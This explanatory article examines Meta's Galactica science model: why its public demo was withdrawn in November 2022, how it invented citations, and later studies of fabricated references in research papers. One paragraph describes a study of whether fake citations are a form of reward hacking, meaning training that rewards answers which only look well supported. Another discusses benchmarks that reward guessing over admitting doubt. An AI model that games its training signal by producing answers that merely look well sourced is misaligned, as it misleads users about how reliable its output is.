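# Meta's Galactica demo: its withdrawal in November 2022 and the lessons for releasing AI models

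## What Galactica was and how its demo was launched and withdrawn

Galactica is a language model for science that Meta's AI research division released on 15 November 2022. Meta published a research paper about it, made the model's files available for download, and opened a public demo website where anyone could ask it to write a summary, lecture notes or a whole scientific article. Scientists who tried the demo soon showed that it wrote falsehoods in the confident style of a journal article and cited papers that do not exist. Meta took the website down on 17 November but left the paper and the model's files available.

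Few members of the public had used a language model by then. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, thirteen days after the withdrawal. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) noted that "hallucination", the word for false content that a model presents as fact, was still a specialist term.

### A model for people with too much to read

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. During training, it predicts each next token in an enormous body of writing and is corrected slightly when it is wrong. A user can then give it an opening, and it will add one likely token at a time until it has produced paragraphs. *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality* (JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues, 2022), an article for Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, gave the example of a prompt asking why Richard Nixon decided to invade Canada.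 The model will supply reasons without checking whether there was an invasion.

Training produces a long list of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Developers can then train the model further so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. Galactica was a base model, meaning it had not been through this further training, although its developers had included some sample questions and tasks in the original training text.

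The Papers with Code team at Meta AI made Galactica. Papers with Code was a website that matched machine learning papers with their code. Ross Taylor, who led the Galactica research, had co-founded the website before Meta bought it in 2019, according to Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*. The Galactica paper has nine authors. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog, Taylor later said the team had eight people, about a tenth as many as other groups building large language models at the time.

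Galactica was meant to address a real problem. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, pointed out that scientists were submitting an average of 516 papers a day to a single preprint server, arXiv, in May 2022. They argued that search engines help only up to a point, because a search engine leads the reader to a review article, encyclopedia entry or database record that a person had to write first. They proposed a model that would absorb the literature and write those secondary texts itself, and they expected this to become "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge". The literature reviews and wiki articles that later embarrassed Meta were therefore close to the centre of the plan.

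The team trained Galactica on a dataset of 106 billion tokens. About 48 million scientific papers supplied 83% of it, and the rest was mostly computer code, reference works and databases of things like proteins and chemical compounds. The dataset was deliberately small for the time; GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model, was trained on at least 300 billion tokens. Other developers scraped text from the web in bulk, but Taylor and colleagues chose their sources and trained the model on them more than four times over, hoping that quality would make up for quantity. They built five versions, with 125 million to 120 billion parameters (the numbers in a model's weights), and capped the largest at a size that a single server could run so that other researchers could use it.

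Galactica did well on the team's own tests. Given the names of 434 well-known equations, the largest model wrote 68.2% of them correctly, against 49.0% for the latest GPT-3. It completed 43.1% of a set of chemical reactions, against GPT-3's 35.1%. On a benchmark of competition mathematics it scored 20.4%, while Google's PaLM, with more than four times as many parameters, scored 8.8%. The published results supported the claim that Galactica beat its rivals, but they also showed that its best version got nearly a third of the equations and more than half of the reactions wrong. Those error rates matter more to a student looking something up than to a researcher comparing models.

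### What went online on 15 November

Papers with Code announced Galactica on Twitter, saying it could "summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles, write scientific code" and annotate molecules and proteins. The post, which Greene (2022) reproduced in *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean*, ended by inviting readers to explore the model and get the weights. Anyone could download the weights under a licence that ruled out commercial use.

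Most people went to the website instead, where they could type a request for a wiki entry, a literature review, lecture notes or a research paper on nearly any subject. Taylor later said one reason for the demo was to learn what scientific questions people would ask a language model. A record of real questions would be useful for further training, which Galactica had not yet had.

The website also carried warnings. CNET's *Meta trained AI on 48M science papers* (2022) quoted one of them: "NEVER FOLLOW ADVICE FROM A LANGUAGE MODEL WITHOUT VERIFICATION." The generated answers came with a cautionary note too. In a passage on limitations, which Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense* quoted, the team told users that language models can hallucinate, that there were "no guarantees for truthful or reliable output", and that a text could look "very authentic and highly confident"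 and still be wrong. In Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B*, the model card (a fact sheet that developers publish alongside a model), the team conceded that Galactica was often prone to hallucination and that "training on a high-quality academic corpus does not prevent this", especially for obscure and little-cited topics.

Meta had therefore described the failure in writing before anyone outside the company ran into it. But JPxG and colleagues remembered the caveats as being at the bottom of a long explanation of how good the website was, and the launch post had none.

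### Two days of public use

The first odd results appeared the same evening. A thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, *Next Into the AI Woodchipper* (2022), opened shortly after 5 p.m., and within minutes people were pasting in Galactica's output, first a pilot study on using hamsters to test laser weapons, then an account of a book about training small Swedish herding dogs to fly attack helicopters. Three and a half hours in, one user posted medical answers that recommended essential oils for asthma, listed cancer among the diseases that vitamin C cures, and gave a supposedly safe daily dose for injecting bleach. The users were pseudonymous, and nobody can reproduce the outputs now that the demo is gone, but they fit what named people reported over the next two days.

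The invented references did the most damage, because they undermined the demo's purpose as a scientific tool. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, asked the demo about subjects he knew well, and it cited papers that do not exist, as The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reported on 17 November. Some citations carried the names of real researchers, and some of the generated articles pointed to code repositories that did not exist either, according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*. A fabricated citation is harder to catch when it names a real researcher, since a reader who recognises the name has less reason to look the paper up.

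The most widely shared example was a wiki article on bears in space. Al-Sibai wrote in *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers* that the article described a Soviet bear named Bars that flew aboard Sputnik 2. Sputnik 2 was real, but it carried the dog Laika. Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review observed that the demo produced such articles as readily as ones about protein complexes or the speed of light. A Columbia University statistics blog quoted his passage in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022).

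Other errors were obvious even to non-experts. When one user asked whether vaccines cause autism, which they do not, Galactica answered no, then yes, then no again within a few short sentences. Another answer suggested that one plus two does not equal three. CNET published both answers, and its reporter also asked for lecture notes on bone biology, which were full of errors and cited references that seemed to be fabricated. Greene, a technology journalist, asked for research papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Galactica produced them, including a plausible-sounding argument about dietary silicon.

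Some of these prompts were traps, such as the requests for the history of bears in space and the health benefits of glass, and Taylor complained a year later that journalists had queried the model "outside its domain". But Black was asking about his own field, and the vaccine question is one people really ask. *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, an article in The Conversation by academics who also asked about their own field, found that the explanations had all the right buzzwords but got the details wrong, for instance by mixing up related algorithms. Good-faith questions produced the same kind of error as the traps, but those errors were less funny and harder to see.

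The examples show that the demo could fail badly on ordinary requests, but nobody in those two days measured how often it did. Greene wrote that everything the demo put out was demonstrably wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the equation scores. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, came closest to a count when he judged 85% of the information in a generated wiki article about himself to be incorrect. But that was only one article, about a living person, and the model was trained mainly on papers.

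### The queries that returned nothing

Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, found that the demo returned nothing for the queries "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS". Vice said automated filters were the likely cause, which is plausible because a base model without filters will continue almost any text.

If so, the filter seems to have screened the words in the request and done little to check what the model then wrote. The demo was useless for research on AIDS, a major medical subject. Yet Greene obtained a text describing white people as the only race with a history of civilization, and another user, asking about linguistic prejudice, got an article claiming that Black people have no language of their own. The team had evidently expected offensive output and tried to prevent some of it, but the filter blocked legitimate researchers and let through much of what it was presumably meant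 to stop.

### The withdrawal

Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November. On Twitter, Papers with Code thanked the community for its feedback and said the team had "paused the demo for now". It added that the models remained available to researchers who wanted to study the work or reproduce the results. The demo was still offline a year later.

Meta launched the demo on a Tuesday and shut it down early that Thursday, so it ran for about 48 hours across three calendar dates. News reports give its lifespan as either two days or three, and both are right. CNET used the 48-hour figure, and Gizmodo wrote "two days". VentureBeat dated the shutdown to 17 November but still wrote "three days", a figure MIT Technology Review also used in its headline.

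The shutdown removed only the demo website. The paper, the code and all five sets of weights stayed public. The download page and the Papers with Code software package, *API for the GALACTICA model*, were both still up in July 2026, when the page for the largest version showed 701 downloads over the previous month. Anyone with the skill to install the model could still generate articles with it, but everyone else had relied on the website's text box.

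Meta's people have given different reasons for the decision. The statement of 17 November gave no reason beyond a reference to feedback, and the team did not reply when CNET asked what had led to the pause. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told CNET the reason was that the people who built Galactica were "so distraught by the vitriol on Twitter". He had posted in a similar spirit on 17 November: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat that the company had acted "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". Pineau called Galactica a research project with a low-key release and said the public had expected of it what they would expect of a product.

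LeCun blames the critics' manners, while Pineau points to the risk to users. Both explanations are probably true. I would discount Pineau's a little because it came with hindsight, after a year in which ChatGPT had made hallucination widely known. But a statement from the week of the demo gives it some support. Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesman, told CNET that Galactica was "not a source of truth" and that the company had no product plans for it, which sounds as if Meta was already worried about what people thought it was. The description "low-key" is harder to accept, since the demo had a dedicated website and a launch post that listed everything the model could do.

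Unlike LeCun and Pineau, Taylor co-wrote the Galactica paper, and he was blunter than either of them about how the demo came to be online. In the statement that Willison reproduced, he wrote that the team was overstretched and "lost situational awareness at launch", releasing a demo of a base model "without checks". He said they had known what the criticisms would be and should have known better.

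## Why the model invented references

Taylor's team had good reason to expect the criticisms, because it had measured invented references while building Galactica. The figures, in the paper's appendix, come from an experiment on how the model should write a citation.

### How Galactica wrote a citation

Scientific papers usually cite earlier work with a number, or a name and a year, and give the full reference at the end. A number means nothing outside its own paper, so before training, Taylor and colleagues rewrote each citation as the title of the cited work and one author's surname, placed between two special markers. A sentence about recurrent neural networks might then contain "Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter" between the markers.

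Galactica learned to write in the same pattern. The opening marker became a likely next token wherever a scientist would normally cite something. In the training text, a title always followed that marker, so the model wrote a likely title, token by token, and then a surname and the closing marker. It never looked anything up, and its training text contained no examples of an author starting a reference and then admitting they didn't have one.

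This works well for a famous paper, because its exact title appears many times in the training data and the likeliest sequence of words is the real one. For an obscure paper, the model can draw on little except how titles in the field tend to sound and who tends to publish there. That would explain why the demo credited real researchers with papers they never wrote.

The team had tried an alternative, which was to give every paper a code of letters and numbers and train the model to write the code. They trained two models with 6.7 billion parameters, one on titles and one on codes, and asked each for the papers behind 1,705 machine learning methods and 4,735 datasets. They then grouped the answers by how often their data cited the right paper:

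| Item to cite | Times cited | Titles: correct | Titles: fabricated | Titles: wrong paper | Codes: correct | Codes: fabricated | Codes: wrong paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 1 | 13.8% | 54.5% | 31.7% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 94.7% |
| Method | 10–24 | 43.0% | 15.8% | 41.2% | 38.8% | 3.0% | 58.2% |
| Method | 500 or more | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% |
| Dataset | 1 | 1.4% | 62.5% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 11.5% | 88.1% |
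| Dataset | 10–24 | 25.7% | 36.8% | 37.5% | 8.3% | 4.8% | 86.9% |
| Dataset | 500 or more | 81.8% | 6.1% | 12.1% | 81.8% | 3.0% | 15.2% |

Titles gave more correct answers than codes for all but the most-cited papers, presumably because a title's words relate to the paper's subject, unlike an arbitrary code. But titles also led to far more fabricated citations, whereas with codes the model's errors were mostly real but irrelevant papers. The team chose titles and noted the trade-off, describing the tendency to hallucinate as a problem "at lower scales", meaning in smaller models.

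Using titles rather than codes was a sensible choice if the only goal was to predict citations accurately. Readers of the demo might have been better off with codes, since software would have had to look up each code to display the paper, and an off-topic paper is easy to spot. Meta could also have kept the accuracy of titles and checked each one against a list of real papers. The team must have done this to fill in the "fabricated" columns, and doing it on the website could have flagged many of the references that embarrassed Meta.

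### What the citation tests measured

Galactica did well on a different set of citation tests, reported in the main part of the paper. For two tests, Taylor and colleagues collected 644 machine learning concepts and 110 concepts from other sciences, each paired with the paper that introduced it. They gave the model a stock phrase such as "In this paper we use ResNet method", followed by the opening citation marker, and it had to produce the right title. For a third test, they took 1,869 passages from arXiv papers that were not in the training data, cut each off just before a citation, and had the model supply the reference.

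The team compared Galactica's results with those of search systems. One matched keywords against papers' titles and abstracts and the sentences in which other papers cited them. Another used a neural network to match passages by meaning, and the team tested it both as published and after further training on 10 million pairs of passages and cited papers. The largest Galactica model named the right paper for 51.9% of the machine learning concepts, 69.1% of the other concepts and 36.6% of the arXiv passages. The best search system on each test found the right paper for 30.9%, 17.3% and 8.2%, respectively.

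The team called this an important result and took it as a sign that language models might replace storing and searching documents. The accuracy figures are impressive, but they treat all errors alike. A search system can only return papers from its index, so even its wrong citations give the reader a real paper to judge. Galactica could cite the wrong paper or invent one. The paper gives no breakdown of these errors for the largest model. Fabrication probably fell as the models grew, so the figures for the 6.7-billion-parameter version likely overstate the problem in the 120-billion one, but nobody outside the team could tell by how much.

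The scores suggested that long documents were likely to contain citation errors. If an article has ten citations and each has a 36.6% chance of being right, on average about four will be right and six will be wrong or fabricated. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.366¹⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. At 69.1%, Galactica's best rate, the chance is still only about 1 in 40.

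Errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that has learned a subject well will get several citations right together, so perfect lists would be more common than 1 in 23,000, though the average of four in ten would not change.

It is also hard to say how far the 36.6% figure applies to the demo. The test was strict because it accepted only the paper cited in the original passage, even when another might have supported the sentence just as well. But it was also generous, because each passage came from a real paper, at a point where a scientist had cited an existing work. On the website, Galactica wrote the sentence as well as the reference, and if the sentence was false, there might be no paper that supported it. Users could also ask about subjects with almost no literature. The team published no count for free writing, and without one any guess of mine would be worthless.

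### What the other tests left out

The paper has a section testing the model for bias, toxicity and misinformation. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch common misconceptions, the largest Galactica picked the right option 26% of the time. Two general-purpose models of the period, OPT and BLOOM, scored 21% and 19%. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that the absolute score was low. Because they had chosen their training text so carefully, they concluded that bad data could not be the only reason language models do poorly on this test.

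Galactica was tested on 1,508 sentence pairs, where an unbiased model would prefer the more stereotyped sentence half the time. Galactica preferred it 60.5% of the time, compared with 67.2% for GPT-3 and 69.5% for OPT, but it did worse than both on stereotypes about age. To measure toxicity, the team had the model continue each of 5,000 opening phrases 25 times and scored the results with an automatic classifier. Galactica produced much less toxic text than the other models. But each continuation was only 20 tokens, a sentence at most, while a user of the demo could ask for an entire article on a racist premise.

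The tests of scientific knowledge had the same gap. They covered single equations, single reactions, multiple-choice answers and single citations. The launch post advertised wiki articles and summaries of the literature, but the paper doesn't measure how accurate those were. It prints a few samples instead, including a wiki article on a component of language models, a survey of a machine learning technique and lecture notes on quantum chemistry. The survey credits multi-task learning to "Caruana, 2017", although Rich Caruana's standard paper on the subject dates from 1997.

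Taylor and colleagues wrote that users need assurance that generated text is "correct and factual", and called a layer of verification critical for any production use. They also noted that Galactica still leaned towards citing popular papers and would probably need "augmentation" before production use. They acknowledged a strong case for retrieval but left it to future work, because they wanted to find out how far a model could get on its weights alone. That was a reasonable research question, but the website offered the unfinished model to people who wanted references.

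### Why likely text is often false

About a week after the withdrawal, the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng explained the underlying problem in a newsletter piece, *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the text in its training set, and a model that makes up facts can still do well by that measure (Ng, 2022). An invented reference with a plausible surname and a title that uses the right vocabulary in the right order closely resembles the training text. Training has no separate penalty for citing a paper that doesn't exist.

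One might hope that a model trained only on true statements would produce only true statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed mathematically why it generally will not. They start with an easier task than writing, which is to look at a plausible statement and decide whether it is valid. Any language model can do this task after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. They then test this classifier on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and prove that

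error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when classifying) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible errors) − δ

The δ term measures how much the model's probabilities differ from real frequencies, and ordinary training tends to make it small. The fraction is also small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. Each birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and one correct one. If the model cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones, its error rate in classifying them is near one half, and the formula implies that nearly everything it writes about them will be wrong.

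Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen only once in a sample is a good estimate of how much remains unseen.

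References are less predictable than spelling but more predictable than birthdays. A paper's title is related to its subject, but knowing a method doesn't tell you who published it or the paper's exact title. The Galactica experiment broadly fits the theory, since the share of fabricated titles fell from 54.5% for methods whose papers were cited once in the training data to zero for those cited 500 times or more. It doesn't test the exact bound, which assumes facts with no pattern at all.

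The theory allows for systems that never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know". A base model behaves differently because it is trained to imitate the full range of text it has seen.

Developers can train a base model further to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore an equally capable one that admits doubt. The researchers propose telling the model to answer only above a stated level of confidence and basing the penalty for errors on that level. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer would lose nine points and a right one would earn one.

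*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examines a related suspicion that further training rewards answers that only look well supported. The study is designed to compare base models with later versions of the same models, partly on questions that have no correct citation. Such training may or may not explain fake citations in modern chatbots, but it cannot be the original cause, because Galactica invented references without it.

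### How far retrieval helps

With retrieval, software searches an index of real documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt. The model writes its answer from those documents, so it no longer has to recall from training whether a paper exists. The best-known test of retrieval for scientific writing is OpenScholar, a system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that its developers described in *Nature* in February 2026. According to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o fabricated 78–90% of its research citations, while OpenScholar cited sources as accurately as human experts. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reported that the researchers found no fabricated citations in OpenScholar's reviews of computer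 science and biomedicine.

OpenScholar did this with an 8-billion-parameter model, a fifteenth the size of the largest Galactica. Its developers also ran GPT-4o inside the same system. In *OpenScholar* (2024), the preprint of the study, experts preferred GPT-4o's answers to human-written ones 31% of the time without OpenScholar's retrieval and 70% of the time with it. These preferences reflect overall quality, and OpenScholar does more than a single search, but the difference suggests that GPT-4o's main handicap was the lack of documents.

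Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, still invent references when they work from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search and found fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it answered only about half the time. Only two of the 26 models ever declined to answer, which is roughly what one would expect if the usual benchmarks penalize declining.

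Even with retrieval, the model still writes the reference token by token, so it can garble a record that the search found correctly, as *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that fabricated references persist even in systems with web search. An obvious remedy is to have the model choose only which paper to cite and have ordinary software copy the whole record into the answer.

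*MagTrace* (Sun and Peng, 2026), a physics study, provides the most direct recent comparison. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 to describe the magnetic structure of 18 materials and cite its sources, first from memory, then with the abstracts from a single literature search, and finally as an agent that could search repeatedly and read full papers. The study scored the citations from 0 to 1 on whether the papers existed, came from acceptable publishers and supported the claim. The score was 0.425 from memory, 0.812 with one search and 0.867 for the full agent. Most of the gain came from the single search, and the agent's further gain was within the margin of error.

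When the model answered from memory, none of the titles it gave could be traced in 25% of the answers that Sun and Peng could check. They published no matching figure for the runs with search, so their study does not show exactly how much fabrication retrieval removed. For cited papers that existed and had an abstract, they also measured how often the abstract contradicted the model's claim. This happened 17% of the time from memory, 5% with one search and 7% for the full agent.

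## The dispute over harm to science

Both sides accepted that Galactica made things up, since Meta had acknowledged this in the model card. They disagreed about how much damage this would do once scientists, students and people with bad motives could use such a model. Most of the argument happened on Twitter within a few days, and LeCun wrote nearly all of the replies for Meta.

### Errors that only an expert would catch

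Black tested the demo on his own subjects and wrote that its answers were "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative", Vice reported. Readers often treat a scientific style as a rough sign of reliability, because writing that way used to take years of training. The style is no longer such a sign once a model has learned it from 48 million papers. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) noted that some mistakes were as small as a wrong date or animal name and took deep knowledge to catch.

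Carl Bergstrom, a University of Washington biologist who studies how information spreads, told CNET that Galactica was a "random bullshit generator". He meant that it produced text without regard for truth, which doesn't require any intent to deceive. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, asked for summaries of his own work and got some that were badly wrong and others that were mostly right. He could tell them apart, but he pointed out that someone who didn't know his work might not, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Why Meta Took Down its 'Hallucinating' AI Model Galactica?*. The article in The Conversation argued that an explanation is no use if readers must already be experts to check it.

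LeCun replied that Galactica was a demo and a writing aid. In a post that Towards AI quoted, he compared it to driving assistance, which leaves the driver in charge. He said it would "greatly reduce your cognitive load" in writing papers but would not write them automatically. In the comments under *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism*, a blog post by the Columbia statistician Andrew Gelman, he called Galactica a "super predictive keyboard" that suggests an author's next words, references, tables and formulas.

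This answer works for researchers writing about their own field, who can reject bad suggestions. Even The Conversation allowed that Galactica might serve them as a fancy autocomplete. But it doesn't work for a student who asks for lecture notes, which the website offered. Experts can't always spot a fabricated citation without looking it up either.

Some users got good results. A commenter under Gelman's post shared an unedited Galactica article on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and it is a sound introduction. Tariq Desai, head of data science at the company ExploreAI, told Analytics India Magazine that Galactica was useful for exploring mathematics. He also asked it for a literature review on whether HIV causes AIDS, which the filter evidently let through, and got a wrong answer with invented research. HIV is among the most studied subjects in medicine, so users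 could not assume that the model was reliable on well-covered topics. The wording of the request may have contributed to the error, since people who ask "whether" HIV causes AIDS often deny that it does.

Miles Cranmer, a Princeton astrophysicist, was excited about the project but advised people never to trust the output or use it verbatim. He suggested treating it as an advanced search of "(sketchy) secondary sources", according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta's latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022). His description seems about right for the demo, though it is very different from what Meta promised in the launch post.

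### Truth and search

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the whole idea, writing that language models have no access to truth, only to information about how word forms are distributed in their training text, The Decoder reported. Her colleague Chirag Shah, who studies search technology, told MIT Technology Review that the models capture patterns in strings of words and give "a false sense of intelligence". In March 2022, the two had published a paper criticising the use of language models as search engines, particularly Google's plans to do so.

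Bender is right that training never compares a sentence with the world. But scientists mostly try to write true things, so a likely continuation of scientific text is often true. Galactica could not have got most of the test equations right if its output were unrelated to the truth. A commenter under Gelman's post made much the same point, complaining that none of the critics would engage with the paper's results.

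MIT Technology Review went further than Bender and suggested that language models might never be able to store, combine and reason about information. That now looks wrong, because GPT-4o with OpenScholar's retrieval combined findings from many papers well enough that experts usually preferred its answers to human-written ones.

Shah and Bender's argument about search has held up better. People who search often don't know exactly what they want, and they learn by comparing sources. Shah and Bender therefore argued that a search system should offer different ways to explore and make sense of information, not just match text or generate an answer. A fluent paragraph gives the reader one synthesis and hides the alternatives. Retrieval removes many fabricated citations but doesn't solve this problem, because software still picks the documents and the model still determines what the reader is told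 about them.

LeCun's keyboard comparison avoids the issue, since nobody relies on a keyboard to check whether a sentence is true. The Galactica paper had proposed a much bigger role for the model, as the next interface to scientific knowledge. After GPT-4 came out, LeCun conceded at a Meta press event in Paris that people who called models of this type unsafe were right, Futurism reported. He added that such models were "also not the future", because he expected a better design to replace them.

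### Predictions of a flood

Black expected generated text to "slip into real scientific submissions", where it would be hard to detect and would influence how people think. He warned of an era of "deep scientific fakes", in which researchers would receive citations for papers they never wrote and other authors would copy those citations into their own papers. He told his followers that a note about possible hallucinations would not be enough because nobody could take the text back once it was out. The Decoder reported these warnings with a broader one from Marcus, who thought Galactica would be the tipping point in a "gigantic increase" in misinformation unless someone stopped it.

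In *A Few Words About Bullshit*, Marcus predicted that high school students would be the first to misuse Galactica, using it to fool their teachers. The Conversation was more worried about fraud. Some people already produce fake papers for profit or promotion, and a model that writes them cheaply would add to the load on peer reviewers, who have little time as it is.

According to Andrew Ng's *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, LeCun answered that people had worried about the misuse of language models before and it largely hadn't happened. The Decoder similarly observed that GPT-3 had prompted fears of a glut of fake news, but none had appeared, even though similarly powerful open-source models were by then available. In a comment on Gelman's post, LeCun wrote that some critics had greatly overestimated the risk and not weighed the benefits fairly.

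The earlier false alarm was reasonable to raise, but it was weak evidence in November 2022 because few people had yet had access to a free website that would write a scientific article for them. OpenAI had released GPT-3 gradually and with controls against misuse, and running an open-source model took technical skill. Ng, who supported the Galactica researchers and disliked the abuse they received, wrote that he was not yet sure whether such a tool would do more good than harm.

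### Harmful articles on request

Greene had a different complaint. Besides the papers on eating glass, the demo gave him articles that recommended self-harm, others that justified hatred of minorities, and incorrect instructions for making an incendiary weapon. He argued that people who spread such material would not say where they got it and could generate a hundred versions as easily as one.

LeCun told Greene to read section 6 of the Galactica paper, on toxicity and bias, but that section doesn't address Greene's charge. Galactica did well on the toxicity test, but none of the tests included an outright request for a harmful article, which is what Greene had made. An automatic toxicity classifier may also miss a hateful argument written in the polite prose of a journal. The section is good evidence against the claim that Galactica was more toxic than other language models, but Greene's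 examples didn't depend on that claim.

LeCun's other replies were more substantial. He wrote to Greene that academics and journalists have a duty not to let anyone fool them, and under Gelman's post he compared the complaints to calling for a ban on kitchen knives because people can stab with them. Anyone who wants a hateful essay can write one without Galactica. The added harm is that the model produces such essays faster and with more polish, but nobody measured either effect. But the demo's filter already blocked some queries, so the team had evidently accepted some responsibility for what people asked for. Gelman also pointed out that if Meta wanted the public to find weaknesses, prompts about antisemitism and crushed glass were a legitimate way to find them.

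Greene overstated his case too, by arguing that no level of hallucination is tolerable, just as nobody would accept cookies with a small share of rat droppings. That standard would also rule out encyclopedias and search engines, because they contain some false information.

### The argument resumes in 2024

In August 2024 LeCun accused Marcus, Black and the software engineer Grady Booch of killing Galactica (Naik, 2024). He wrote that, contrary to the critics' predictions, language models had not hurt the scientific publication system, "let alone destroyed" it, and that if anything they had helped.

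Black answered that LeCun had killed Galactica himself by overselling it, and that Meta was right to take the demo down. But the two men were closer in their views than their tone suggested. Black said that he used language models in his own research and wanted more work on them, along with safeguards for public trust in science. He also approved of leaving the weights online for researchers.

LeCun's earlier account of who was responsible for Galactica's withdrawal is more useful than either man's later one. In his 2022 comments under Gelman's post, he wrote that the Galactica team, rather than the publicity staff or the managers of Meta's research lab, had decided to withdraw the demo. The critics applied pressure, but people at Meta chose how to respond to it.

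### Fabricated citations in published papers

Researchers can check LeCun's claim about scientific publishing, but all the evidence concerns later models, and none of the studies below traces a citation to Galactica. The Decoder predicted in 2022 that stopping Galactica would not solve the problem because researchers might turn to general-purpose models that were even less accurate, and researchers did turn to general-purpose models. Pineau told VentureBeat that Galactica had hallucinated less than other models, but the Galactica paper includes no comparison of long generated texts that would confirm this.

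In the largest study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 onwards. The papers came from three preprint servers, where researchers post work before peer review, and from a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed journal papers.

Their software took the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large academic databases. This matched 95.1% of references. A language model then flagged references that were probably not to academic works, so that the team could exclude them, and helped repair badly extracted titles for another search. Finally, the team searched Google Scholar for the remaining references.

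Some real references still failed every check, usually because of odd formatting or an obscure source. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not count every unmatched reference as fabricated. The unmatched share had been fairly steady until late 2022, so they treated that level as the ordinary error rate and counted only the excess above it:

| Collection | Main subjects | Papers checked | Estimated fabricated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
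|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social science, law, humanities | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued through December, the four collections would have gained 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025, though these would be a small share of all references, about one in 370 in PubMed Central. Nearly two-thirds of the August total was in PubMed Central, so peer review was clearly not stopping them. Zhao and colleagues also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references that were later published in journals, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated citations remained in the published versions. On arXiv, where moderators screen submissions but don't systematically check reference lists, an estimated 78.8%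 got through.

These findings fit Black's forecast fairly well. Most of the affected papers had a few bad references among many good ones, as one would expect if generated text were slipping into real submissions. Many of the fabricated citations named real scientists, who had an average of 68.8% more publications than the people named in comparable genuine citations. The team also found a growing number of works on Google Scholar that match no real publication but already appear in other papers' reference lists, much as Black had predicted.

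The fear of wholesale fakes has less support. On arXiv, the share of papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by only about 0.1 percentage points, while the share with a small proportion unmatched rose by 3.6 points. But this test would miss a fraudster who cited real papers, so it is weak evidence about organised fraud. Fabricated shares below 0.4% in three of the four collections are also hard to reconcile with Marcus's "gigantic increase", at least within science, though he was talking about misinformation generally, which these data don't cover.

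The method assumes that nothing else pushed up the unmatched share after 2022. There is some evidence that language models caused the increase, since the arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more fabricated citations (a correlation of 0.44). The estimate leaves out real papers cited for claims they don't make, which Zhao and colleagues believe are more common and harder to detect. The harm to the literature is therefore probably greater than the table suggests.

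A smaller study, *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), examined individual papers. It covered everything published in 2024 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language technology, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, including their workshops. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that does not exist. Most of these papers were from 2025, and half were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference. More than 100 of the EMNLP papers appeared in the main conference or its companion volume rather than in workshops, where review is lighter. Many people in this field study language models, so they had more reason than most to know that the models invent references. ACL, the association that runs the conference of the same name, has since issued a statement on rejecting, without a full review, papers that contain hallucinated references.

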